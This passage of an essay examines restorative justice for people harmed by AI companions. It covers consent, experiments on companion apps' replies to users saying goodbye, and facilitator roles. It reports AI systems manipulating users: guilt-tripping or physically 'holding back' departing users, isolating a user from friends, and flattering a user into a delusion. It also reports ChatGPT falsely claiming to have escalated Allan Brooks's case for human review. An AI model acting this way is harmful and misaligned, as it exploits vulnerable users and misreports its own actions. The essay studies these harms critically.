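Partner abuse is the human case most like harm by an AI companion, and it is also where restorative justice is most controversial. Critics, including the Australian criminologist Julie Stubbs, argue that coercive control undermines consent. Coercive control is a pattern of domination, through isolation, threats or dependence, that limits a person's freedom to refuse or leave. A woman who has learned to avoid her partner's anger may agree to meet him because refusing seems dangerous, and tell the facilitator that the decision was entirely hers.

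The critics also distrust the apology. An abusive man may apologise after each assault and be affectionate for a while, which persuades his partner to stay. A conference that ends in a tearful apology could repeat this part of the abuse, and the presence of a professional could make the apology more convincing.

Defenders of restorative justice agree that coercion makes consent worthless, but they think trained people can usually detect it. The European Forum for Restorative Justice's *The use of restorative justice in cases of violence against women* (2024) says that professionals check whether participation is voluntary before and during the process. They can look for coercive control and manipulation, and they stop if they find a risk. The victim doesn't have to meet the offender. She can write a letter, have the facilitator carry messages, or speak to someone who stands in for him. She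 can also use the process to talk to her own family about the abuse, without involving him.

The Forum says restorative justice should never be used to push a woman into accepting a harmful relationship, and should not replace prosecution in these cases. It also thinks refusing to offer restorative justice has risks, because a victim who wants answers and cannot get a supervised process may contact the offender alone.

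The two sides have also argued over the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women. Article 48 bans mandatory mediation and similar procedures. Some lawmakers, including those in the Spanish region of Navarre, have treated this as a reason to prohibit restorative justice in cases of such violence. The Forum replies that the article bans compulsion and that the treaty never mentions restorative justice. This seems the better reading of the text, but it doesn't answer the critics' concern that a process can be voluntary on paper and still involve coercion.

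There is too little evidence to settle the matter. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Restorative justice conferencing for domestic and family violence and sexual violence* evaluates a scheme in the Australian Capital Territory. The researchers interviewed 16 participants and 47 professionals and others involved with the scheme, and analysed 28 post-conference surveys. They concluded that the scheme was working effectively overall, with high satisfaction, and that victims could meet some of their needs even when the offender took only a limited part. The result is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and participants' satisfaction doesn't show how often screening misses a frightened victim. The Forum cites research finding that trained facilitators can reduce most of the risks of a meeting, but it is a network of restorative justice organisations and so has an interest in that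 finding.

Most users who stay with an AI companion are probably not afraid of it, although the woman whose companion threatened suicide was afraid. But a companion is on the user's phone at any hour, including while she is deciding what to do about it.

A harmed user is also much easier to protect from an AI companion than a wife is from an abusive husband. No facilitator can guarantee that the husband will stay silent for two weeks, but a provider can close the chat and stop the notifications. A facilitator who suspects manipulation can, with the user's permission, read what the companion wrote to her instead of weighing two conflicting accounts.

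### What companions write when users say goodbye

AI companions put pressure on users who are trying to leave a conversation, and there is experimental evidence that this pressure works. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, and found one in 23% of conversations with the old chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12% of conversations in the other two sets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest.

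They then tested six of the most popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

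The researchers' average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%. Their definition is also broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which friends often do. More worrying replies were rarer. About 8% of farewells on the five apps drew a reply implying that the user was hurting the companion by going, and 5% drew one in which the companion held the user back or refused to let her leave. The researchers chose popular characters on three of the apps, and some of these may have been written as possessive. But all of these replies came after four messages, before the companion could have learned much about the user, and Flourish shows that a companion can do without such tactics.

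To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers later paid them 17 cents for each extra minute, but hadn't told them this in advance.

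A separate group of 1,137 adults read a one-line goodbye to a fictional app, followed by one of the same replies or a neutral one. They rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, separate group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
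| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let her go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that she is leaving without giving an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, counts the messages people sent after the hint of "one more thing". The increase is so large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half.

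People stayed out of curiosity after the hint of "one more thing," and seem to have stayed partly out of anger after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the participant replied politely, even though they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. One reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

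In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the researchers repeated the "one more thing" reply after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The reply worked equally well at both times. Curiosity rose, while enjoyment stayed about the same as in the control group.

The last column of the table is the most troubling for consent because it shows that a user's own sense of whether a companion is pressuring her is a poor safeguard. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit the app, warn others about it and, to a lesser extent, see the company sued. The most effective tactic, the hint of "one more thing", did not measurably change any of these reactions, though readers did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

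But warning a harmed user about manipulation may help. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement for a talk by De Freitas, says that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they noticed the manipulative intent. Someone could therefore show her the common tactics, ideally with examples from her own chats, before she decides anything.

The people in these experiments were ending a conversation, not deciding whether to forgive a companion. Jessie's users also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have been in a hurry to leave. De Freitas and colleagues say the effects of long-term use remain to be studied. Still, one sentence in a chat changed what people did next, even though they had no attachment to the chatbot and the sentence didn't make the chat more enjoyable. Forgiving a companion is a much bigger decision,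 and a user should not have to make it in the chat.

### Users who depend on a companion

Guilt had no measurable effect on how long people stayed with Jessie. The researchers had expected this because the relationship was so short. Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in an earlier study by De Freitas, about half of Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. De Freitas has since described companions as targets of both attachment and caregiving, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. On that view, a user may find it hard to leave because the companion comforts her and because she feels responsible for it.

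A user who depends on a companion can still freely agree to some things involving it. People nearly always make decisions about those they love while attached to them, and nobody thinks this invalidates every decision to stay married. A rule that dependent users cannot freely agree would also be difficult to apply, because many users depend on a companion to some degree and there is no agreed threshold for counting a user as dependent.

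It is more useful to ask what is interfering with a particular user's choice. Micky Small's main problem was false information. She could understand a true answer, but she was asking ChatGPT, which was the wrong source. A user who believes her companion is a conscious prisoner inside the company's servers has a similar problem. Her agreement to go back isn't informed until someone explains what the companion is, how it produces its replies, and what remains uncertain about both.

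The woman whose AI companion reminds her to take her medication may know exactly what went wrong and still feel unable to refuse, because she has no other source of help. Explaining language models to her would not change that, but she might feel freer to refuse if a nurse phoned every morning to remind her instead.

Loneliness is harder to deal with because nobody can supply a friend on request. If a user understands what happened, has had time to think and still wants her AI companion because she is lonely in the evenings, she is making an ordinary choice under poor conditions. The facilitator should respect her choice and try to improve those conditions.

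### Teenagers

A teenager's agreement needs more protection than an adult's. The preamble to the Victims' Rights Directive, as quoted by the IIRP, a training institute for restorative practices, warns that age, maturity and imbalances of power can limit a victim's ability to make an informed choice. The Council of Europe's recommendation gives a parent, guardian or other suitable adult the right to attend any restorative process involving a child.

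*The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* (Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 studies and describes why a child's consent may not be free or informed. Children may not fully understand the proceedings, may be more open to suggestion from adults, and may have undiagnosed speech or language difficulties. They may also feel they have to take part to avoid a harsher penalty. The review concerns children who have committed offences, whereas a harmed teenager faces no penalty. But she may be just as suggestible, and losing the companion may feel like a punishment. De Freitas and colleagues did not test adolescents, so there is no direct measure of whether manipulative farewells affect them more.

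Parents cannot always decide for a harmed child either. Suppose a 15-year-old has told an AI companion that her father hits her, and the companion has encouraged her to hurt herself. If the father must approve any process, he will probably learn what she said about him, and he has a reason to refuse. Under the revised EU directive, if a parent's involvement in a criminal offence creates a conflict of interest, no step that requires consent may depend on that parent's consent. A facilitator should likewise be able to turn to another adult, such as a school counsellor.

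With that support, a teenager could agree to hear an explanation from the provider or to tell the provider what the companion did to her. She should not have to decide whether to resume the relationship. If a companion has seriously harmed a child, adults should keep it away from her, and asking for her permission to bring it back would make her responsible for her own protection.

### Can the companion consent?

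The Council of Europe requires the consent of everyone who takes part, including the offender. This protects the offender from being forced to confess or accept an unfair agreement. It also gives the victim more reason to value an apology, because the offender chose to make it.

An AI companion can easily produce the words "Yes, I'd like to make this right," but if the provider instructed the character to refuse, the same model would probably produce a refusal. Because the provider can reverse the answer with a line of text, it doesn't commit anyone to anything. The character also can't decline a process that the provider has decided to hold, or leave partway through.

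That argument does not depend on whether AI systems have experiences. If they did, people would have reason to ask what a model wants, but a character written to please one user would be poor evidence of that. Repairing the harm does not require the character's agreement.

The provider is the party that must consent, because it can acknowledge the facts, change the system and pay for amends. Sometimes others must agree too, such as the company whose model the app runs on or, on some platforms, another user who wrote the character. That user may have meant no harm and may not want to meet anyone, in which case the provider can correct or remove the character without a meeting.

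Companies need less protection from pressure than people do. If a provider agrees to take part because of a threatened lawsuit, the user still gets her explanation. If a regulator orders the provider to explain itself, the process is no longer voluntary on both sides, so it isn't restorative justice in the usual sense, but the user may still benefit. Her own participation should stay voluntary in either case.

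### A test of free agreement

These rules and experiments suggest a practical test. A harmed user's agreement to stay with a companion, or to take part in a repair process, is free enough to act on if she decides while away from the companion, after a pause, with help from someone independent, and if refusing would not leave her worse off in any way the provider could have prevented. Nobody has tried the test on harmed users, and it may need to change once somebody does.

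The provider can easily meet the first condition by closing the chat. Nobody asks the user to decide anything inside the app, and the companion doesn't write any messages about the process.

Two weeks seems a reasonable starting point for the pause, because one of the young women who gave up a companion could not stay away for more than a few days, and a decision made on the third day might mainly reflect how much the user misses it. But if the chat stays closed until she accepts the provider's apology, she may accept any apology to get it back. The provider should therefore tell her at the start when the pause will end, and keep to that date whatever her answer to the apology. Someone who relies on the companion for practical help may need a shorter pause.

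The independent person should not be paid by the provider or be a relative who has always hated the companion. Their main task at this stage is to check that she understands the choice. They can ask her to explain in her own words what the companion is, what it did, and what will happen if she says no. If she says that it will be heartbroken, they need to explain further.

A harmed user always loses something by leaving, and the provider cannot relieve any loneliness that follows. But it can give her the same refund, explanation and copy of her conversations whether or not she returns, and it can let her keep her right to sue. It should ask for her agreement to each term separately. She can withdraw later without giving a reason, and somebody should ask her after a month whether she still wants to continue.

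The test is deliberately required only of users who want to stay, not of those who want to leave. Losing a companion by mistake can be painful, but a user who stays by mistake remains exposed to whatever harmed her.

The test limits what providers and facilitators may arrange, but an adult can still open a new account on her own. This is a reply to the obvious objection that the test is paternalistic, since people can forgive a husband without first seeing a counsellor. If she passes the test and still chooses a companion her friends think is bad for her, they can tell her so, and the provider can offer supervision.

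If she does not pass, the facilitator should postpone the repair process, but the provider can still do much of its work. It does not need anyone's forgiveness to delete an instruction that makes a character act possessively, refund a subscription, or check whether the same instruction has harmed other users.

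## Who could prepare and run a repair process

A facilitator first checks that the harmed user is choosing freely. Restorative justice conferences have a standard procedure for the rest of the facilitator's work, and the ten trials that produced the results on apologies and satisfaction used it. Most of its steps could work for the user of an AI companion, but a few have no obvious equivalent when the other side is a company.

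### A conference, step by step

Sherman and colleagues set out the procedure in eight steps. The facilitator first talks to the victim and the offender separately, explaining what a conference is and asking each whether they would take part. In these talks, she may also discover, for example, that a burglar who has admitted the crime still plans to blame the householder for leaving a window open. Otherwise, the victim would first hear this at the conference.

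Next, the facilitator chooses a time that suits the victim and finds a private room where everyone can sit in a circle. Conferences have taken place in police stations, prisons, community centres and schools. A bad venue can put victims off, and Skinner and colleagues mention meetings at an offender's home that felt unsafe or intimidating.

On the day, the facilitator introduces everyone by their emotional connection to the crime, so that nobody wonders why a stranger is listening. The offender gives his account first. People are often angry when they describe the harm, and the facilitator has to let them say so without letting them gang up on him. Skinner and colleagues warn that harassment or aggressive questioning can make an offender defiant, and earlier research has linked defiance to more offending. Sherman and colleagues mention a prolific burglar who had nightmares for years after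 a long conference at which two of his victims were furious with him.

The facilitator waits until people have fully described the harm before asking how the offender might repair it. If she moves on too soon, the victim may feel that everyone wants to get the unpleasant part over with. She writes down what the group agrees, and the offender signs it during a break for refreshments and informal conversation. She then files the agreement with a court, a police unit or another body that can check whether he keeps to it, so that the victim doesn't have to follow up with him herself.

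The meeting usually takes one to three hours. The facilitator doesn't negotiate. In victim-offender mediation, the mediator controls the discussion much more, often focuses on compensation, and may carry messages between two people who never meet.

Most facilitators trained in this method were police officers, so the good results do not depend on having a facilitator from outside the justice system. The conferences also varied widely, because the trials tested them under everyday conditions and hardly any trials ensured that every step took place. Nobody knows which of the eight steps a programme could safely leave out.

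### What good delivery seems to need

The best evidence on this comes from the October 2025 review by Skinner and colleagues for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to prevent youth violence. They gave each programme for young offenders one point for each of nine features. Three were preparation for the victim or offender, the presence of supporters, and the presence of community members. Others included whether the victim attended, whether the offender had admitted responsibility, and whether people expressed anger or guilt.

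In the intention-to-treat analysis of 17 evaluations, each extra point in a programme's score was associated with 7.4% lower odds of reoffending. A programme that scored three points higher would have about 21% lower odds (1 − 0.926³ ≈ 0.21). In the analysis of young people who received the treatment, the score was not significantly associated with reoffending.

Good preparation may mainly help more people reach the meeting. That would improve the results for everyone assigned to a programme without changing the results for those who completed it. But the two analyses drew on partly different studies, and the difference could be due to chance. The score also combines things an organiser can arrange, such as supporters, with things she can't, such as an offender's guilt, so it doesn't show that preparation alone reduces reoffending.

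The reviewers had low confidence in these estimates. All the randomised trials raised concerns about bias, and most of the other studies had weaknesses too. Many programmes also kept young people out of court, which can reduce reoffending by itself.

Skinner and colleagues also looked at what staff and participants had told evaluators. Short-term funding led to high staff turnover, and a court official said one American project had "too many philosophies working there". The reviewers recommend stable funding over several years, manageable caseloads and regular training, including for people who only refer cases. One police officer said that even a 30- or 40-minute lecture would have helped, because nobody had told officers which offences were eligible. Elsewhere, referrals dwindled as youth workers forgot that the service existed, and some police officers told victims not to waste their time.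 None of the studies in the review reported what a programme cost.

A provider's customer support staff would be in the same position as those officers. They would be the first to hear from most harmed users, so a repair process would get few cases if the staff didn't know about it.

### The same steps with an AI companion

In the earlier invented example of the woman whose companion kept her from her friends, the facilitator would talk to her away from the app and ask what she wants to know and whom she would like to bring. The facilitator would then talk to the provider, which should send someone who understands why the companion behaved as it did and someone with the authority to promise changes. Ideally, one employee would do both, because several company staff facing one user would be intimidating.

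The facilitator should also check that the provider accepts the basic facts. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, a few of whom had tried to report harm. One said a lead developer told people who complained that they must have said something to cause it. Another had a reply from a Replika moderator suggesting they had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. These are the users' own accounts, and the study did not include people who had left after severe harm. But a company that starts by blaming the user is like an offender who denies the crime, and the facilitator should not arrange a meeting until the company accepts the basic facts.

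The meeting is easy to schedule. It can take place in a room or on a video call, but not inside the companion app, because that would be like holding it at the offender's home.

The woman's friend Dana could come as her supporter. Dana also has her own experience to describe, because she spent two months wondering why her friend had stopped coming to dinner.

Chat logs can replace some of what an offender would normally supply from memory, but they may be far too long to read. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, an average of more than 20,000 each. At ten seconds a message, a facilitator would need about 57 hours to read an average log. The researchers had a Gemini model label the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient,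 and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model agreed with the human readers almost as well as they agreed with each other, though neither agreement was close to perfect.

A facilitator could therefore use software to find the relevant messages and then read them herself, with enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them. In this case she would need the character's instructions, the saved notes and the messages about the woman's friends, but not everything the woman had told the companion about her health or her marriage. The woman should see the selection first and be able to remove anything. The facilitator should also remove other people's names where she can, as the Human Line Project arranged for some of the logs in Moore and colleagues' study.

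Three of the eight steps have no clear counterpart:

- **Introductions by emotional connection.** Dana has such a connection, but the provider's representative may never have heard of either woman until last week.
- **The offender's own account.** An employee can explain the logs and the instructions but cannot describe doing it. The character can generate a first-person account, but nobody should treat that as a memory of why it wrote the messages.
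- **Filing the agreement.** No court or police unit is waiting to receive it. The woman could have it written as a contract, and the outside tester who checked the companion could check it again after three months, but somebody still has to act if the provider breaks its word.

The first two gaps could make the meeting less moving. Conferences without a personal victim tend to be shorter, with fewer tears and less remorse, and the same may be true of conferences without a personal offender. A meeting with a company may therefore be more likely to produce explanations and changes than the emotional relief some crime victims describe.

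### Support from people who have been through it

Supporters are a standard part of a conference, but the people chatbots have harmed most may have none. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had collected from users and from their families and friends. Social isolation appeared in 57% of the reports and relationship breakdown in 33%. These people chose to report serious harm and nobody verified their reports, so the figures can't be generalised to all chatbot users. They do suggest that a facilitator will meet users who have nobody to bring as a supporter.

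Friends can also be unsympathetic. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed received death threats after posting about her companion. Another, a therapist, said members of their own support group had called them "double-crazy".

The Human Line Project's support group is one alternative. It has around 200 members, who talk in text channels and weekly calls on Discord, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Some are recovering from what the group calls "spirals", in which long conversations with a chatbot left them with false beliefs or an unhealthy attachment. Others have a relative or partner who went through one. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, helped found the group after ChatGPT convinced him in May 2025 that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption.

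The moderators already do some of a facilitator's work. Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that they talk to each newcomer by video call before letting them in. They started doing this after people still in crisis joined and posted long, often AI-generated messages about their delusions. Newcomers then write an introduction, which helps them see how similar their stories are. If someone goes back to the chatbot, several moderators contact that person to say they can return to the group.

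The group also has a separate channel for families, because many users are relieved to talk through their delusions in detail, which relatives can find very painful to hear. A facilitator should prepare a user and her husband separately for the same reason. He may also have been harmed, and may be too angry to support her.

Members say they most want human company and people who will disagree with them. James, a member, told NPR that conversations with any friction were hard at first because ChatGPT had offered none. Members also want companies to change. According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), the Human Line Project aims to achieve this through the courts and regulation.

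The long-term users in Eom and colleagues' study mostly wanted to keep their companions, and supported safeguards that were transparent and proportionate. One user, for example, accepted intervention over suicide but not restrictions that "neuter the personality of the AI". Some found existing safeguards humiliating, including a user who felt stigmatised when ChatGPT's tone changed and a badge appeared under its reply.

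Nobody seems to have surveyed the support group's members about whether they would want an apology or a meeting with a provider. The project's questionnaire for relatives and friends lists harms from hospitalisation to divorce but has no question about what would help. The project could easily add one, and anyone planning a repair process should want the answers before designing much else.

A member of the group could make a good supporter for a harmed user. The group would be less suitable as a facilitator, because it campaigns against the companies and puts people in touch with lawyers. Brooks, who became the project's first employee, is suing OpenAI.

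### A bot that asks for apologies

Some online communities have tried using software for part of the facilitator's job. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* describes ApoloBot, which Bich Ngoc Doan and Joseph Seering built for disputes between people on Discord. A moderator mutes someone who has insulted another member and enters both names. The bot opens a private thread with each of them and asks the victim whether they want an apology. If they do, it tells the offender that an acceptable apology could end the mute early. The moderator reads the apology before the bot passes it on, and the victim decides whether to accept it. If anyone refuses or the time runs out, the mute continues.

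Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators, six of whom then installed the bot for four weeks. Only two of the six used it, because the others had no suitable cases. One of the two, who ran a small gaming community, said that people who apologised through the bot went back to behaving normally, whereas people given an ordinary mute tended to stay hostile. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not interview any victims or offenders, and offenders have a reason to apologise insincerely because an apology can end the mute early.

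Moderators thought the bot would suit jokes that had gone wrong or criticism that had turned into insults, but not scams or the publication of someone's private details. Several doubted that an apology delivered by a bot would seem sincere. In one community, a rumour spread that the bot was recording everything people said, and members kept objecting even after the moderator corrected the rumour. The moderators also worried that victims who asked for an apology and heard nothing could be hurt again.

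ApoloBot leaves the important judgements to people, and that division of work could also suit companion cases. Software could pass on documents, track deadlines and alert the facilitator when a provider had failed to answer. A person would decide whether an apology was fit to send.

### Choosing the facilitator

Nobody has compared different kinds of facilitator in companion cases, so the ratings below are judgements.

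| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Privacy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion | None | Cannot investigate or keep its promises | No new reader | Very high |
| Another AI system | Depends on who makes it and pays for it | Good at searching records, unreliable with vulnerable users | A second company may receive the chats | Very high |
| Provider staff | None | Know the product, often unprepared for distress | Can often see the chats already | As much as the provider will fund |
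| Clinician | Good if the provider does not pay | Can assess risk, may never have run a conference | Strong duty of confidentiality | Low |
| Independent mediator | Good if the provider does not choose | Can prepare and run a meeting, needs technical help | Can work from excerpts | Low at first |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Good, but may have its own case to pursue | Can investigate, may lack restorative training | May have to disclose records | Medium, and can group similar cases |

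Brooks first turned to the chatbot itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read more than a million words of Brooks's conversations for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him it was escalating the conversation for review. Hours later it said the case was marked for human review as "a high-severity incident". None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not escalate conversations for review. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brooks recalls demanding accountability from the chatbot and being told that it was like a rocket ship with no return button. However frank that answer sounded, it was not a reliable account of ChatGPT's design, because the chatbot had also invented a review process.

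Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. After an automated exchange, he got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, he got a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt went no better. Adler accepts that OpenAI gets an enormous number of messages and that many support staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis. Training would help staff respond to those people, but it would not make staff independent of OpenAI. Provider staff should take part in a repair process as one of the two sides, and somebody else should run it.

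AI should only search records and handle administration in a repair process, with a person checking what it finds, because a facilitator that began to agree with a user's delusion would be dangerous. Google's Gemini helped to free Brooks from his delusion by eventually telling him that ChatGPT's claims were impossible, but some members of the support group have had unsettling experiences with Gemini too. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on conversations from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, and found that current ones still behave in ways characteristic of such spirals.

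Clinicians are most useful at the screening stage, where they can tell whether someone is well enough to take part and arrange treatment if not. Morrin and colleagues judged that 55% of the reports they analysed described delusions, and 41% mentioned a loss of insight, meaning the person could not recognise the beliefs as false. Clinicians don't have to run the meeting as well, and there are too few of them for that to be a good use of their time.

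An independent mediator with restorative training is the best person to run most cases. A mediator used to commercial disputes may need to unlearn the habit of pushing for a settlement. Payment is another difficulty. The same provider may appear in hundreds of cases and each user in only one, so a mediator whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to favor it. Providers could instead pay into a common fund, and each user could pick a mediator from a list that providers do not control.

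A fairly small number of mediators may be enough if few users ask for a repair process. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which could be about 560,000 people, according to Michigan Public. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, and it leaves out other kinds of harm, but it gives some idea of scale. Suppose one in a hundred of these users asked for a repair process and each case took 20 hours. A mediator working 1,500 hours a year could handle 75 cases, so 5,600 cases would need about 75 mediators. If one in ten asked, the cases would need about 750 mediators, and most users would probably have to settle for a written explanation and a phone call.

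A regulator or ombudsman could supply the missing eighth step by keeping the signed agreements and acting when a provider breaks one. It could also spot repeated complaints about the same product. If forty users complained about the same possessive character, the regulator could investigate the character's instructions once and send all of them the findings. Each user could then decide whether she still wanted her own meeting. New Zealand has already used a restorative process for many people harmed by one kind of product, surgical mesh.

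## Who answers for the harm: the AI or its provider

A facilitator can't arrange a meeting until she knows who will meet the harmed user. Air Canada once argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2022 the chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, which rejected its argument in 2024 and ordered it to pay him about C$800.

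Few people want remorse from a ticketing chatbot, but the user of an AI companion may, because her relationship was with the character and she may hardly have thought about the company. However, whoever answers for a harm also has to be able to do something about it.

### Four candidates and five powers

The character, the model, the provider or, on platforms where users write characters for one another, the character's author might answer for the harm. A harmed user needs someone who can find out what happened, explain it, make amends, bear a loss and change. A facilitator can check who is able to do these things without first deciding whether AI systems have minds.

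| Candidate | Know what happened | Explain it | Make amends | Bear a cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Only what the current chat and saved memories contain | Can generate a plausible reason but not check it | Words only | None, on the ordinary view | Only if someone rewrites it |
| Model | Keeps no record of past chats | Researchers can study it, with difficulty | None | None, on the ordinary view | Only if the provider retrains or replaces it |
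| Provider | Has the logs and instructions, if it keeps them | Partly | Refunds, compensation, records | Money, customers, permission to operate | Yes |
| Author | Knows what they wrote, but usually not the chats | Can say what they intended | An apology, perhaps little more | Could lose their account | Can rewrite the character but not the model |

A party that loses nothing by causing harm has less reason to prevent it, so a penalty can serve a purpose other than revenge. An AI character has no money or job to lose. The provider could delete it as a punishment, but the user might be the one who grieves.

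A user who creates a companion character usually bears a small share of the responsibility for harm it causes. The creator of the companion that threatened suicide made it possessive, but probably never saw the conversation and could not control how the model would play the part. Character.AI offered the character to other users. The creator could help by rewriting it, and might want to apologise, but the platform should answer for having published it.

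Sometimes the provider is two companies, one that runs the app and another that supplies the model. If the harmful replies stop when someone edits the character's instructions, the fault was probably in the app. If other characters on the same model also produce them, the model is a more likely cause. A harmed user can't run these tests and shouldn't have to. The company she signed up with should answer to her first, then work out with its supplier who pays.

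### Which AI would be apologising?

Suppose an AI companion called Theo tells a user in March that her friends are only using her. In April the provider moves the app to a newer model, rewrites Theo's instructions and deletes several saved notes. When Theo apologises in June, it has the same name and picture, but almost nothing that produced the March messages is still in use.

Responsibility for a past act depends partly on being the same person who did it, and in 1694 John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness of one's past actions. On a simple version of his view, Theo could answer in June for what it remembered doing in March. But a memory that a company can add or remove at will is a poor basis for responsibility. The provider can delete Theo's memory of March, or paste the March transcript into a character that has never met the user, and that character would apologise just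 as fluently.

Copying makes it even harder to say who answers for the harm. If the user rebuilds Theo on another platform from her saved chats, two Theos share the same past. Derek Parfit imagined a person dividing into two and argued that there may be no answer to which one is the original. For AI characters, this kind of division is ordinary. One Theo could apologise and behave well from then on while the other carried on as before.

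If the provider rolls back to an earlier model, that model may predate the harm. Apps can also route messages in the same conversation to different versions of a model, so the messages that hurt the user may have come from more than one version.

Repairing an AI also conflicts with having it apologise. The more of the harm's cause the provider removes, the less the AI that apologises resembles the one that did the harm. If the provider changes nothing, it is plainly the same AI, but the user has no reason to trust it. A human offender does not have this problem, because a burglar who gives up burglary is still the person who broke in.

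The law treats a company as the same body even after its staff and products change, and the company still owes its old debts. A provider can also make the question of Theo's identity much less important by keeping a dated record of the model version, instructions and memories used to produce each message. The user can then see which of these the provider has replaced.

### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

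Allan Brooks demanded an explanation from ChatGPT before he approached OpenAI. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives the fullest account. Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025 and soon named it Lawrence, after an imaginary butler he and his friends joked about. It persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. According to the *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), filed for Brooks against OpenAI and Sam Altman, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

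On 24 May he spent half an hour passing ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini and Gemini's objections back to ChatGPT, until he could no longer believe Lawrence. ChatGPT then wrote a long apology that listed what he had lost, including his time, trust and credibility, and said, "You deserved better boundaries from me." It also made him PDFs, one titled "gaslighting log".

Much of that list was accurate, because the conversation contained the facts. ChatGPT's explanation was less reliable. It told Brooks that it was trained to follow logic and pattern, "to help construct, not to deceive", but it had no evident way to check why it had misled him. Generated explanations also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini had compared Brooks to Einstein some days earlier, when he first described his theory to it. It called the theory almost certainly false only after he asked in more neutral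 terms.

ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported itself, telling Brooks, "Someone real is reviewing this." Adler knew from four years at OpenAI that ChatGPT had no such ability. But he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the claims were so convincing he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He had to ask the company to be sure. If these claims could make an expert doubt what he knew, an ordinary user had little chance of recognizing them as false.

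OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved "an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson didn't mention the false reports. A newer version may well be safer, but OpenAI also ran the earlier one and can still answer for it.

OpenAI's support team sent Brooks one reply that wasn't generic. The agent wrote that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". This was a real acknowledgement from the party with the power to act, but the email had no surname at the bottom, and neither Milton nor the complaint mentions any offer of amends. Brooks decided to sue after reading the email.

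Brooks's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's confession shows that OpenAI knew what was happening to him. That seems wrong, because the chatbot was drawing on text in the conversation and, around the same time, invented a review by OpenAI staff. Adler found better evidence that the company could have known. He ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed, programs that label messages, on one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT replies. They flagged about 86% of the replies for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks he was special. Adler chose a bad conversation, and the rates varied between conversations. Still, a check of this kind would have identified Brooks long before he wrote to support.

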